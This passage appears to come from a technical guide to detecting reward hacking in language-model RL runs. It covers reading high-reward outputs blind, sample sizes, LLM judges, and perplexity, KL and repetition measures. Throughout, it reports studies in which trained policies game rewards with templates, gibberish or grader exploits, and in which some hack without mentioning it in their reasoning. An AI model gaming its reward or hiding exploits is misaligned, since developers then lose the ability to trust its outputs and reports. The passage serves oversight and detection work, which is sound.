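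A program should shuffle the outputs and hide where they came from, because a reader who knows that a text earned a top reward will probably look for either brilliance or cheating. Human readers could also follow the rules that *J-Zero* (2026) gives its language-model judge. The judge sees two answers in random order and must not guess which system wrote them. It picks a winner and separately flags any answer that is degenerate, for example because it loops, echoes the prompt, leaks instructions or stops mid-sentence. The separate flag is useful because the judge has to pick a winner even when both answers are terrible.

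Hiding the source only works for a while, because a reader who has seen a few outputs from a templated policy will recognise the rest. It is therefore better to record a quality rating for each output before revealing the sources and rewards.

These ratings also test the reward. Kwa and colleagues show that if the reward's error is independent of true quality and has a much heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of outputs with rewards above t approaches the overall average as t rises. If the tails are light enough and quality has no upper limit, average quality keeps rising instead. So if a reader who doesn't know the rewards finds the high-reward slice no better than the random sample, the reward may be flawed even if none of the text looks strange. They also note that error and quality do not seem to be independent in practice, which could make the top outputs worse than average.

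Some evidence suggests that reading outputs side by side helps readers detect reward hacks. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested language models on 517 coding transcripts, about half of which contained hacks. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45 per cent on detection when it read transcripts one at a time and 63 per cent when it read them in groups. A larger share of honest transcripts in the group also helped. The transcripts were synthetic and the readers were models, so people might benefit more or less.

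*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) measures how many of an agent's actions a reviewer has to read before reaching a confirmed exploit. Its tool starts with kinds of action that are more common in one group of runs than in the others. On three benchmarks, the first exploit was, on average, the 1st, 4th and 3rd action in the tool's order, compared with the 6th, 91st and 29th in a random order. When the tool did not compare groups, the average position was 62nd on the second benchmark and almost the same as before on the other two.

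If the policy reasons before answering, the reader should look at the reasoning too, but the policy may be using an exploit that doesn't appear there. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) reports that models which hacked frequently after RL did not consistently mention it in their reasoning, and when they did, it was generally in passing.

### Noting what recurs

A checklist of known patterns is a good start, but the reader should also write down anything else that keeps appearing. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 a case where an agent found the correct fix by searching a code repository's history. The model called this a routine step until the researchers gave it a report describing the exploit.

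Once the reader has a list of features, a script or a language model can count them in the policy's outputs and in the reference model's. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) did this for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. After RL, its responses were on average 166 words longer and had 6.8 more bullet points. The share that ended with a question inviting further conversation rose by about 18 percentage points, and the share that praised themselves, for example as "comprehensive", rose by 11. The counts show what changed but not whether it is reward hacking, because users may well want some of the extra detail. Comparing the rewards of outputs to the same prompt with and without a feature gives a first idea of whether the feature raises the reward.

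Language models can also draft the list. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes one method, in which a model lists the differences between paired outputs from two systems, then summarises or clusters them. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) found that an improved version did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders, which are networks that extract interpretable features. The language model's descriptions were typically more abstract. A description like "more formal" can hide that every output has the same opening sentence, so the inspector should keep the examples behind each entry.

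### How many outputs to read

If a fraction p of a group of outputs are hacks, the chance of missing them all in n random readings is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, we need

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

If 1 per cent of all outputs are hacks and all of them are in the top 5 per cent by reward, one in five outputs in that top group is a hack. Reading 14 outputs from the group then gives about a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one hack. Sampling from all outputs at random would take 299 readings for the same chance. The advantage depends on how concentrated the hacks are among the high-reward outputs.

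| Hacks among all outputs | Group the reader draws from | Hacks in that group | Readings for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | All outputs | 1% | 299 |
| 1% | Top 5%, with all the hacks | 20% | 14 |
| 1% | Top 5%, with half the hacks | 10% | 29 |
| 1% | The 60% that passed a verifier, with all the hacks | 1.7% | 179 |
| 0.1% | All outputs | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | Top 5%, with all the hacks | 2% | 149 |
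| 0.1% | Top 1%, with all the hacks | 10% | 29 |

The fourth row shows a problem for verifiable rewards. If 60 per cent of outputs pass, reading only those leaves just 40 per cent fewer outputs to read.

These figures assume that the reader recognises every hack. A reader who recognises only 60 per cent of them needs 24 readings instead of 14. One strange output also doesn't establish a pattern, and a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least three hacks requires 30 readings. The outputs should come from different prompts where possible, because eight answers to the same prompt may share a quirk that appears nowhere else.

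Finding no hacks in 14 outputs is good evidence only against hacks that make up more than about 19 per cent of the slice, so the run could contain rarer ones. Still, most people can read 14 short answers in a few minutes, and reading 30 doesn't take much longer.

### Repeating the inspection

A policy can learn an exploit quickly. In another experiment, *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* added half a standard deviation to the reward whenever a response contained the word "absolutely". The table shows the percentage of responses containing "absolutely" during training, for a model that answers directly and one that reasons first.

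| Training step | Answers directly | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 40 | 3% | 15% |
| 70 | 19% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% |

An inspection at step 40 would have found nothing unusual in the first model's outputs. By step 70, the second model used the word in nearly every response, so its high-reward outputs would have looked much like a random sample. Only a comparison with the reference outputs would have shown that this frequent use was new.

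An earlier run doesn't reliably predict when an exploit will appear. *SimHack* (2026) recorded 325 RL runs on programming problems and found that when hacking began depended on the training recipe, chance, and the starting model's tendency to hack. Sampling more outputs per prompt made hacking start earlier, and ordering the problems from easy to hard made it worse.

It therefore makes sense to inspect outputs at regular intervals, and again after any sudden rise in reward. The reference outputs need sampling only once. Saving checkpoints between inspections lets the inspector go back and find when a pattern began.

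### Using a language model as the reader

A language model can read some of the outputs when there are too many checkpoints for people to review. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to score batches of responses from policies of different sizes. GPT-4o gave each batch two scores from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more severe reward hacking. One score covered token-level artifacts, such as odd punctuation, repeated tokens and nonsense, and the other covered stylistic regularities, such as templates and repeated openings or closings. The researchers averaged the two scores and also had GPT-4o summarise the patterns it found.

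Reward hacking in the Llama models was mild. Artifacts were rare, but many responses began with "Certainly" or ended with a question like "Would you like additional information?" The smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, scored 0.25, and scores fell as the models got larger.

The smallest Qwen model, Qwen3-0.6B, scored 0.30. Nearly all its responses began with "Unfortunately", followed by "I must inform you" or "I must disclose", and then changed the subject with "However". The responses occasionally contained artifacts, such as an admission of a mistake in a data-breach report that ended "The rest proceeds as usual." Scores for the Qwen family also tended to fall as model size increased, but less smoothly, with small rises at 4 billion and 32 billion parameters.

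Many of the templated Qwen responses were truthful. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a style that earned high rewards regardless of content. On average, deceptive responses scored only slightly higher than honest ones, so the rubric mostly measured something other than dishonesty.

Scoring whole batches lets the judge spot templates, but its written summaries are more informative than the averaged score. A batch with 0.6 for style and 0 for artifacts averages 0.30, the same as a batch with 0.3 for each, though the first is a fluent template and the second contains some nonsense. Because the judge scored only the policies' responses, the results don't show how much of the templating was there before RL. An inspector could give the same judge separate, unlabelled batches from the high-reward slice, the random sample and the reference model.

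### What this method misses

An exploit doesn't have to earn a top reward. If a correct answer earns 1 and neat formatting earns 0.3, a policy that can't solve a problem may learn to write an empty but neatly formatted answer. This earns more than an untidy failure but less than any real solution. Some hacks earn even less because they fail the tests they were meant to pass. Ranking within prompts helps on problems the policy never solves, and the random sample helps if the exploit is common. The course page from walkinglabs also recommends checking the outputs whose length has grown most and those with the most repeated phrases, which may have middling rewards.

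Readers can also mistake an exploit for quality. The labellers behind a reward model may have liked long, confident answers with headings, and readers may like them for the same reasons. Their ratings will then seem to confirm that the reward is working, even if the source of each output is hidden from them. Checking facts takes much longer than reading for style. RL may also make wrong answers more persuasive, though *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* argues that bugs may explain much of the evidence for this effect.

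An agent's transcript may contain no evidence of reward hacking. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a language model the task, the agent's transcript and the result, and asked whether the agent had hacked the reward. The model missed 65 per cent of the hacks and wrongly flagged 62.5 per cent of the honest runs. A transcript shows what an agent tried to do, but to find out whether the attempt affected the reward, the inspector may also need the grader's source code and a record of what the grader received.

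## Measuring perplexity under the base model

A perplexity score covers every token, including four stray symbols that a reader can skim past in a long story. Nobody has time to read every output of a run, but scoring them takes little compute because a frozen model can score a whole output in a single pass without generating anything.

### Computing the score

The inspector feeds the scoring model the prompt followed by the output, looks up the probability of each token that actually came next, and keeps only the values for the output's tokens. The rest of the calculation is the same as for the sentence about the cat:

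PPL(y|x) = exp[ −(1/T) · Σ log s(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

Here s is the scoring model's probability, and the sum runs over the T tokens of the output. In pseudocode:

```
def score(model, prompt, output):        # two lists of token ids
    logp = log_softmax(model(prompt + output))
    nats = []
    for t in range(len(output)):
        row = len(prompt) + t - 1        # each row predicts the next token
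        nats.append(-logp[row][output[t]])
    return exp(mean(nats)), nats
```

Without the "- 1", the code would look up each token in the prediction for the token after it, and good text would get a very high perplexity. A quick test is to score an ordinary paragraph and the same paragraph with its words shuffled. The shuffled version should have a much higher perplexity.

The prompt affects the perplexity of an answer even though its tokens don't count towards the average. For example, an answer that repeats an unusual surname from the question is far more predictable when the scoring model is given the question.

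Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, has to be off. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) disabled it when they reproduced the summarisation work by Stiennon's team in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, because token log-probabilities are otherwise not reproducible. Storing the token ids that the policy sampled is also safest, because converting them to text and back can produce different tokens, especially if the text is gibberish.

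*DiPO* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula with the policy itself as the scoring model. This measures the policy's confidence, which doesn't help detect reward hacking. For example, Ziegler's policy trained without a KL penalty wrote the same gibberish after all three passages, so the perplexity of that string under the policy was probably close to 1.

### Choosing the scoring model

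Either the base model or the reference model is a reasonable choice for measuring perplexity. An output can have a high perplexity under the base model because of anything the policy learned after pretraining, including habits that the developers taught it on purpose, such as answering a plain question with headings and bullets. The reference model has usually learned those habits already, so a high perplexity under it is more likely to result from RL. But if an earlier round of RL taught the reference model a strange phrase, the phrase will have a low perplexity under that model. Scoring the outputs under both models takes little compute, and if a phrase is improbable only under the base model, the policy probably learned it before the current run.

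A third option is to score the text with an unrelated model. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) compared ways of steering Qwen3 and SmolLM3 models towards or away from a topic or style in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*. They scored all the text with OLMo2-13B because they didn't know how steering had changed the steered models' probabilities.

Scores from models with different tokenisers are not directly comparable. Suppose two scoring models both give a 400-character output a total of 150 nats. If one splits it into 100 tokens, the average is 1.5 nats per token and the perplexity is 4.5. If the other splits it into 80, the average is 1.88 and the perplexity is 6.5. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead gives 0.375 nats per character for both.

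**Chat templates.** Chat models receive each prompt inside a template, with special tokens that mark where each turn starts and ends. An instruction-tuned reference model should get the same template as in training. For a base model, a plain format such as "Question:" and "Answer:" may work better, because the special tokens may be very rare in its training data, which can make the text after them harder to predict. In both cases, the policy's outputs and the reference model's outputs need the same format.

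**End markers.** A base model may give a low probability to the token that ends an answer because it predicts that the text will continue. If that token has a probability of 0.001, it adds 6.9 nats to the total negative log-probability. When the output has ten other tokens averaging 1.5 nats, this raises the perplexity from 4.5 to 7.3. With 500 other tokens at the same average, it makes almost no difference. The simplest solution is to leave the end marker out of the average and record its value separately, since a very low probability can indicate that the answer stops mid-sentence.

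Scoring also has to stop at the first end marker. Huang and colleagues found that the original summarisation code always sampled 48 tokens, even after an end marker, and later replaced the surplus with padding. Scoring the raw samples would include text that the reward model never received. They also advise against using the same token for padding and the end marker, because code that removes the padding then removes the real end marker too.

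If the policy reasons before it answers, the reasoning and the answer should have separate scores. Otherwise 2,000 tokens of ordinary reasoning can hide a 20-token answer that makes no sense.

### Averages over a run

The main result is a list with one perplexity per output, but graphing the whole run requires an average. Pooling all the tokens gives long outputs more weight. For example, if nine gibberish outputs have 50 tokens each at 3 nats per token, and one good output has 1,000 tokens at 1.5, the pooled average is 1.97 nats, a perplexity of 7.1. Averaging the mean for each of the ten outputs gives 2.85 nats, a perplexity of 17.3, which better reflects that nine outputs in ten are gibberish. Averaging the perplexities themselves is a bad idea because a single output with a perplexity of 1,000 among nine at 5 gives an average of about 105. The median is safer, though it hides rare failures.

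Library metrics can report entropy per output rather than per token. For PPO (proximal policy optimisation), Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* defines the logged entropy as a sum over each output's tokens, averaged over outputs. If the outputs have 50 tokens each, a logged entropy of 60 nats is 1.2 nats per token.

When β is 0, the trainer described in Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* saves memory and time by not loading the reference model. Unsloth's *Advanced RL Documentation* now lists 0 as the default β, and Swift, another training library, logs the KL divergence only if β is nonzero. Someone who accepts the defaults may therefore have no KL graph, and no reference model in memory to compute one.

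In that case, scoring needs a separate pass. The inspector runs a frozen copy of the scoring model over saved outputs, either after training or on another machine during training. The trainer should save each output's prompt, token ids, reward and log-probabilities under the policy. If training changed only a small adapter attached to the network, switching off the adapter restores the starting model.

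### Entropy plus KL

With the reference model as the scoring model, perplexity combines two properties of the policy. For any single output,

−log ρ(y|x) = −log π(y|x) + log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Averaging this over the policy's samples gives the earlier split of the KL divergence in a different order, with the left side as the *cross-entropy*:

cross-entropy = policy entropy + KL divergence

The exponential of the cross-entropy per token is the perplexity, pooled over tokens. The table shows four invented cases.

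| Whose outputs | Entropy per token | KL per token | Cross-entropy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 7.4 |
| Varied policy, close to the reference | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 8.2 |
| Rigid policy, far from the reference | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 8.2 |
| Slightly more focused policy | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 4.1 |

For both policies with a perplexity of 8.2, the reference model gives the typical token a probability of 0.12. The varied policy gives its typical token about 0.14, while the rigid policy gives its typical token 0.74. The rigid policy writes nearly the same thing every time, and the reference model would rarely have written it. Perplexity alone doesn't distinguish these policies, so the inspector should also record entropy and KL.

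In two of the runs by Huang and colleagues, a 1-billion-parameter policy reached KL divergences of around 50 and 85 nats on summaries of at most 53 tokens. Some of its summaries had no spaces, such as one beginning "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". The two runs earned higher rewards than the others even after the KL penalty, but GPT-3.5 preferred the policy's summaries to human-written ones less than 20 per cent of the time.

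A divergence of 85 nats is at least 1.6 nats per token. If the policy's entropy had been 0.3, the perplexity could have been as low as e^1.9, or 6.7, which is unremarkable. The KL divergence of 1.6 per token would still have stood out. (The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.7, so this is only a rough calculation.)

The last row of the table is closer to a sound run. RL makes the policy more focused, and if the answers it comes to favour were already common under the reference model, perplexity falls. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found this pattern with verifiable rewards. The RL-trained model's responses had base-model perplexities that closely matched the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) sampled 16 solutions per problem and also found that training shifted the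 policy towards text with low base-model perplexity. A rise in perplexity during such a run is therefore worth investigating, even if the absolute value is still low.

### Why estimated KL can be negative

The identity holds only if the model that scores the samples is also the reference for the KL divergence, and the samples come from the policy itself at temperature 1, without top-k or nucleus sampling. True KL divergence is never negative, but top-k sampling can make the estimate negative. It also distorts the entropy and the perplexity.

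For example, one position in an output might have two likely tokens, A and B, and forty unlikely ones. The reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.45 each and the other forty 0.0025 each. RL has flattened the policy, which gives A and B 0.30 each and the others 0.01 each. A top-k sampler with k = 2 picks only A or B. The table shows the averages in nats.

| Quantity | Sampling from the policy | Sampling only A and B |
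|---|---|---|
| Negative log-probability under the policy | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Log-ratio | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Negative log-probability under the reference model | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| Perplexity under the reference model | 17.7 | 2.2 |

The columns still add up, because the equation holds for every single output. But the values in the right-hand column are no longer the policy's entropy, KL divergence or cross-entropy. The sampler has hidden the 40 per cent of the policy's probability that lies on the unlikely tokens. For any sampler μ, the average log-ratio is

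KL(μ, ρ) − KL(μ, π)

so it is negative whenever the sampler's distribution is closer to the reference model than to the policy.

Hugging Face warns that a minimum output length can have the same effect. The sampler cannot pick the end marker until the output is long enough. If the policy puts most of its probability on the end marker before then, all the tokens the sampler can pick have a lower probability than under the reference model.

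Many GRPO runs will never show a negative KL estimate, because the trainer uses the formula r − log r − 1, which is never below zero. In the majority-vote example, the same formula gives 0.09 when the true divergence is 0.31, so the graph would look normal while understating the divergence by a factor of about three.

This kind of mismatch is fairly common. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (Wang, Steeves and Liu, 2026) surveyed RL libraries, technical reports and public recipes, and found an uncorrected mismatch between the sampler and the policy in 7 of the 55 entries that disclosed how they sampled during training.

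The mismatch can also damage the policy. In one set of runs, Wang and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on mathematics with truncated sampling and counted answers over the length limit as failures. Long answers failed more often, so on average training pushed down the tokens the sampler picked, and the lost probability went to tokens it never picked. Accuracy on held-out problems fell from 45.8 to 28.1 per cent after 25 steps and to zero after 50. In shorter runs, entropy rose by about 0.012 nats per step with truncated sampling but didn't rise with exact sampling.

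An inspector can avoid most of these problems by drawing a fresh, untruncated sample at temperature 1 from a saved checkpoint. The inspector can also compute the entropy and KL exactly at each position by summing over the whole vocabulary, since a scoring pass through both models produces all the probabilities. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) describes a way to reduce the computation by summing exactly over only the policy's most probable tokens and sampling one extra token to estimate the rest.

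Reweighting the samples works in some cases. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) corrects its KL estimate for samples from an older version of the policy, using the ratio of the current and older versions' probabilities. Reweighting can't correct for truncation, because truncated samples contain no examples of the missing tokens.

*Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that nucleus sampling from a reference model also draws from a different distribution than the one used to score the text. Reference outputs sampled this way look unusually predictable, so ordinary untruncated outputs from the policy can seem suspicious by comparison.

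### Damage that the average hides

Suppose an output has 100 tokens, of which 95 have a surprisal of 1.5 nats each and 5 are stray symbols with a surprisal of 12 nats each, or a probability of about six in a million. The average is (142.5 + 60) / 100 = 2.03 nats, so the perplexity is 7.6, compared with 4.5 if all the tokens were clean. That rise is visible, but differences between prompts could easily produce a larger one. If the same five symbols are in an output of 1,000 tokens, the perplexity is 4.7, which is too small a rise to notice. The five least likely tokens average 12 nats in both outputs.

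The story about the reporter from *Rubric Curriculum RL* is this kind of case, with a few symbols in the middle of good prose. To find such places, the inspector can average only the least probable tokens. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, introduced this statistic as Min-K% Prob:

Min-K%(y) = (1/E) · Σ log s(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), summed over the least probable k per cent of tokens

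E is the number of tokens in that group. Min-K% Prob was designed for a different purpose. It tests whether a model saw a text during pretraining, on the theory that unseen text contains more words to which the model assigns low probability. It ranked a randomly chosen seen text above a randomly chosen unseen one with an average probability of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for perplexity and 0.5 for guessing.

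Shi and colleagues chose k = 20 after trying values from 10 to 50, but that is probably too high for detecting stray symbols. In the 1,000-token output, the least probable 20 per cent would contain 5 symbols and 195 clean tokens, and would average only 1.8 nats. Averaging over a small fixed number of tokens, such as the five least likely, would be more sensitive.

Ordinary text also contains improbable tokens. When a story introduces a character, any particular name is unlikely, but some name has to come next. *Gap-K%* (2026) describes Min-K%++, a later version of the statistic that accounts for this by comparing each token's log-probability with those of the alternatives at the same position. A name with a negative log-probability of 9 nats is only slightly surprising where the model's average is 7, but a symbol with the same value is very surprising where the average is 0.5.

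The log-ratio is another way to tell them apart. A new name is usually improbable under both the policy and the reference model, so its log-ratio is close to zero. If RL has taught the policy to insert a symbol, the policy may give it a probability of 0.9 while the reference model gives it six in a million, which makes the log-ratio nearly 12.

A plot of each token's surprisal, in nats, against its position shows where the improbable tokens are. In good prose, most values are low, with isolated peaks at names, numbers and unexpected words. Nonsense may appear as a cluster of peaks, which is easier to see after averaging over a moving window. If all five symbols in the example fall within ten consecutive tokens, the average for that window is 6.8 nats. Repeated nonsense can be harder to spot, because each repetition makes the next one more predictable.

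Colouring the text is often more convenient. Huang and colleagues coloured each token blue if it was the pretrained model's first choice, yellow if it was second or third, and red otherwise. The colours show where a trained model departs from the pretrained one. However, a good fourth choice gets the same red as a stray symbol ranked 40,000th, so a colour scale based on nats is better for finding damage.

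Isolated peaks can also come from successful training. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that RL changed reasoning mainly at a small set of critical tokens, which the base model would not have ranked first. So the inspector has to read the text around a peak before calling it damage.

### Setting a threshold

Whether a perplexity is suspicious depends on the kind of text and the scoring model. A poem, for example, normally has a higher perplexity than a solution to an arithmetic problem. The simplest baseline is the perplexity of the reference model's own outputs for the same prompts. The inspector scores these outputs in the same way and flags any policy output with a perplexity above their 99th percentile.

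Human writing would be a worse standard, because a threshold based on student essays might flag the normal style of a modern chat model. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, found that all nine recent models they studied, including versions of Claude and GPT, used more rare word sequences than people do. In the Olmo family, the difference between a model's text and a plainer paraphrase of it grew from the base model to the instruction-tuned one, and again to the reasoning model.

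Clark and colleagues also used RL to train a small Qwen model to describe events in English, with a penalty for length. Without a KL penalty, the model nearly always left out the optional word "that", even when the length penalty was small. Optional words are often easy to predict, so leaving them out could raise perplexity without any reward hacking.

**False alarms.** By definition, about 1 per cent of the reference model's outputs are above the 99th percentile. If RL had changed nothing, about 16 of the policy's 1,600 outputs would be false alarms. If instead 16 of the 1,600 are hacks and the threshold catches 80 per cent of them, it would flag about 13 hacks and 16 clean outputs, so more than half of the alarms would be false. If all the hacks are among the 80 outputs with the highest reward, applying the threshold only to those 80 would flag the same 13 hacks and probably one clean output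 at most. Combining the reward and perplexity rankings is much more useful than using perplexity alone.

Each extra test adds false alarms. An inspector who uses one threshold for perplexity and another for the five least likely tokens can set each at the 99.5th percentile to keep the combined false-alarm rate to about 1 per cent.

The threshold is an estimate. With 1,600 reference outputs, 16 are above the 99th percentile, and the true false-alarm rate is probably between 0.6 and 1.6 per cent. With 200 reference outputs, only two are above it, and the true rate could be between 0.1 and 2.8 per cent. These ranges assume independent outputs, so they are too narrow if many outputs share a prompt.

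**Length.** Perplexity varies more by chance in short outputs because it averages over fewer tokens. As a rough illustration, assume that the negative log-probabilities of tokens are independent, with a mean of 1.5 nats and a standard deviation of 2.5. The 99th percentile of perplexity is then about 16 for outputs of 20 tokens, but 5.8 for outputs of 500. A single threshold would either flag many harmless short answers or miss long ones that are clearly abnormal. For outputs of one or two tokens, like the nearly empty summaries in the experiments by Pang's team, perplexity is of very little use.

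The surprisal of an output's least likely token, by contrast, tends to rise with length. If one clean token in 200 has a surprisal above 9 nats, the chance that a clean output contains at least one such token is 39 per cent at 100 tokens and over 99 per cent at 1,000. Both thresholds should therefore come from reference outputs of similar length. If RL has made the outputs so long that no reference output is comparable, the inspector can score successive blocks of, say, 200 tokens.

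Eight reference outputs per prompt are too few to estimate a 99th percentile for each prompt, but they are enough for an average. The inspector can subtract each prompt's average reference log-perplexity (in nats) from the log-perplexity of each policy output for that prompt, then compare the differences across all prompts. To set the threshold, the inspector should compare each reference output with the average of the other seven, because including an output in its own average would make the difference too small.

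If someone has already checked which outputs are good, an inspector can fit a perplexity threshold to those labels. Li and colleagues do this for mathematics, using perplexity under the policy. They choose the value that best separates right from wrong answers in the two latest batches, and use it only if the difference is statistically clear on both sides. Wrong answers tended to have higher perplexity, but the two groups overlapped, and the relationship did not always hold early in training. An inspector looking for an unknown exploit doesn't have such labels, so the reference outputs are usually the only available standard.

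### Plotting perplexity against reward

The most informative graph has one point per output, with reward on the horizontal axis and average nats per token on the vertical axis. Average nats work better than perplexity because a few outputs with extreme perplexity would compress all the others into a line at the bottom. The same graph should show the reference model's outputs in another colour and the threshold as a line. If the threshold depends on length or prompt, the vertical axis can show each output's distance from it instead.

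Candidates for reward hacking are in the top right of the graph, where reward and perplexity are both high. In the earlier example with 24-token outputs, the fluent sentence had a reward of 2 and averaged 2.5 nats per token, while the gibberish had a reward of 8 and averaged 7.5. A policy that wrote a mixture of the two would produce two separate clusters. If its gibberish was always the same, those points could overlap, so the graph should show how many outputs each point represents.

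A correlation coefficient is a poor substitute for the graph. In a healthy run, perplexity may fall as reward rises, and 16 strange outputs out of 1,600 may not reverse that trend. A more sensitive test compares the share of outputs above the threshold in the high-reward slice with the share in a random sample. For a pass-or-fail reward, separate histograms of the average nats for passes and failures can replace the graph.

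Some outputs with high reward and high perplexity will be good. *SAGE* (2026) sampled 64 responses to each of two competition geometry problems from several models and measured their perplexity under Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Base. The paper's training methods, which encourage exploration, produced more high-perplexity responses than standard RL. *SAGE* interprets these responses as signs of less common lines of reasoning. That may well be right, but perplexity would also be high if the policy had found an unusual way to cheat.

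An original style can also raise perplexity. In experiments by Macocco and colleagues, one fine-tuned model described a sound as "Softly rustling fabric, like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer". Sentences like this had high perplexity because they were original. Across 48 combinations of model and steering method, the rank correlation between average perplexity and fluency, as judged by a language model, was zero, partly because repetitive nonsense had low perplexity. The researchers conclude that perplexity may be suitable for comparing models but is less reliable for judging individual texts.

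This is a strong argument against automatically deleting or penalising outputs based on their perplexity. It matters less when perplexity only determines which outputs a person reads first, since a reader can tell the line about the sock from "Love this ride instantly tightly" in a few seconds.

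## Loops, templates and other text the perplexity score misses

A threshold for high perplexity catches stray symbols and word salad but misses any loop that runs long enough. Each copy of a phrase makes the next copy easier to predict, so perplexity falls as the loop gets longer.

### Why repetition lowers perplexity

Suppose a policy writes a nonsense phrase of ten tokens and then repeats it over and over. The base model, which is used for scoring, might give the first copy an average surprisal of 4 nats per token, the second 0.5, and every later copy 0.1.

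| Copies | Average nats per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 55 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 1.53 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 0.32 | 1.4 |

The clean text in the earlier example of stray symbols had a perplexity of 4.5, so three copies of this nonsense are enough to bring its perplexity down to a normal level, and 20 copies bring it far lower.

The original finding that repetitive text can have lower perplexity than human writing comes from Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens from GPT-2 Large with each of several methods, and computed the perplexity of each set under the same model. Human text had a perplexity of 12.38. When the model always chose the most probable token, the perplexity was 1.50, and 74 per cent of the passages ended in a phrase repeated at least three times. When it sampled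 from its whole vocabulary, fewer than 1 per cent ended that way, but the text was often incoherent and its perplexity was 22.73.

Holtzman and colleagues found the effect for nearly every phrase they tried, including random ones, so it doesn't depend on the phrase making sense. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) reports that in more than 90 per cent of cases, a single earlier copy of a sentence raised the probability of repeating it.

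Newer models behave the same way. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) repeated sentences up to 200 times in the input of eleven models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. After one copy, the median token of the next copy had a probability above 95 per cent. After 200 copies, it was above 99.7 per cent in every model.

### A threshold at each end

Macocco and colleagues scored their steered models' text with OLMo2-13B and print five continuations with their perplexities. The lowest score, 4.29, went to a loop that begins "Carrots are carrot, carrots are carrot". Two plain sentences about carrots and vitamin A scored 5.15, a sentence about London's population 14.41, and the opening of a story about a rabbit 17.47. The highest score, 50.31, went to "What is the sound of the carrot?" This is a good sentence, but it is short, and few texts mention the sound of a carrot. A filter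 that flags text with a perplexity above 20 would flag only this question and miss the loop.

The test therefore has to be two-sided. An inspector can flag outputs whose perplexity is above the 99.5th percentile or below the 0.5th percentile of the reference model's outputs. The lower threshold is less reliable, because successful RL often lowers perplexity and simple, correct answers also score low. A low score is best treated as a reason to run the repetition measures described below.

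Low perplexity is not evidence that the text is right. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove that if a transformer of the type they analyse predicts any sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence with very low perplexity that it predicts wrongly.

A good answer that ends in a loop can pass both thresholds. If 400 tokens of good text average 1.5 nats and the 100 tokens of the loop average 0.05, the whole output averages 1.21 nats, a perplexity of 3.4. The moving window that shows clusters of stray symbols as peaks also shows loops, as long stretches near zero.

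### Measuring repetition within one output

Several simple measures detect loops without a language model. Most of them count *n-grams*, which are sequences of n consecutive tokens. The table applies them to two invented texts, with each word as one token and a length limit of 12 tokens:

- Loop: "the bus was late the bus was late the bus was late"
- Sentence: "the bus was late so we walked home in the rain"

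| Measure | Loop | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio (distinct words / all words) | 4/12 = 0.33 | 10/11 = 0.91 |
| Distinct 2-grams / all 2-grams | 4/11 = 0.36 | 10/10 = 1 |
| Share of 3-grams that repeat an earlier one | 6/10 = 60% | 0/9 = 0% |
| Compression ratio (original size / compressed size) | About 1.8 | About 0.9 |
| Longest span that occurs twice | 8 words | 1 word |
| Reached the length limit | Yes | No |

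The longest repeated span in the loop is "the bus was late the bus was late", which starts at the first word and again at the fifth. The two copies overlap, which is normal in a loop. The sentence repeats only the word "the". Its twelfth and last token is an end marker, so the length limit didn't cut it off.

The compression ratio comes from zlib, a standard compression program that replaces a repeated string with a pointer to its earlier copy. It shrinks the loop from 50 bytes to about 28. The sentence grows slightly because the compressed format adds a few bytes. The ratio is much more informative for long texts. *Demystifying OPD* (Luo, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) counts an output as repetitive if it is longer than 10,000 characters and its last 10,000 characters compress by a factor of more than 10. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) found a ratio of about 2.3 for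 500 news summaries by journalists, joined into one text. The 10,000-character rule would miss any loop in a short summary, so the rule for shorter tasks needs to check fewer characters and use a lower threshold.

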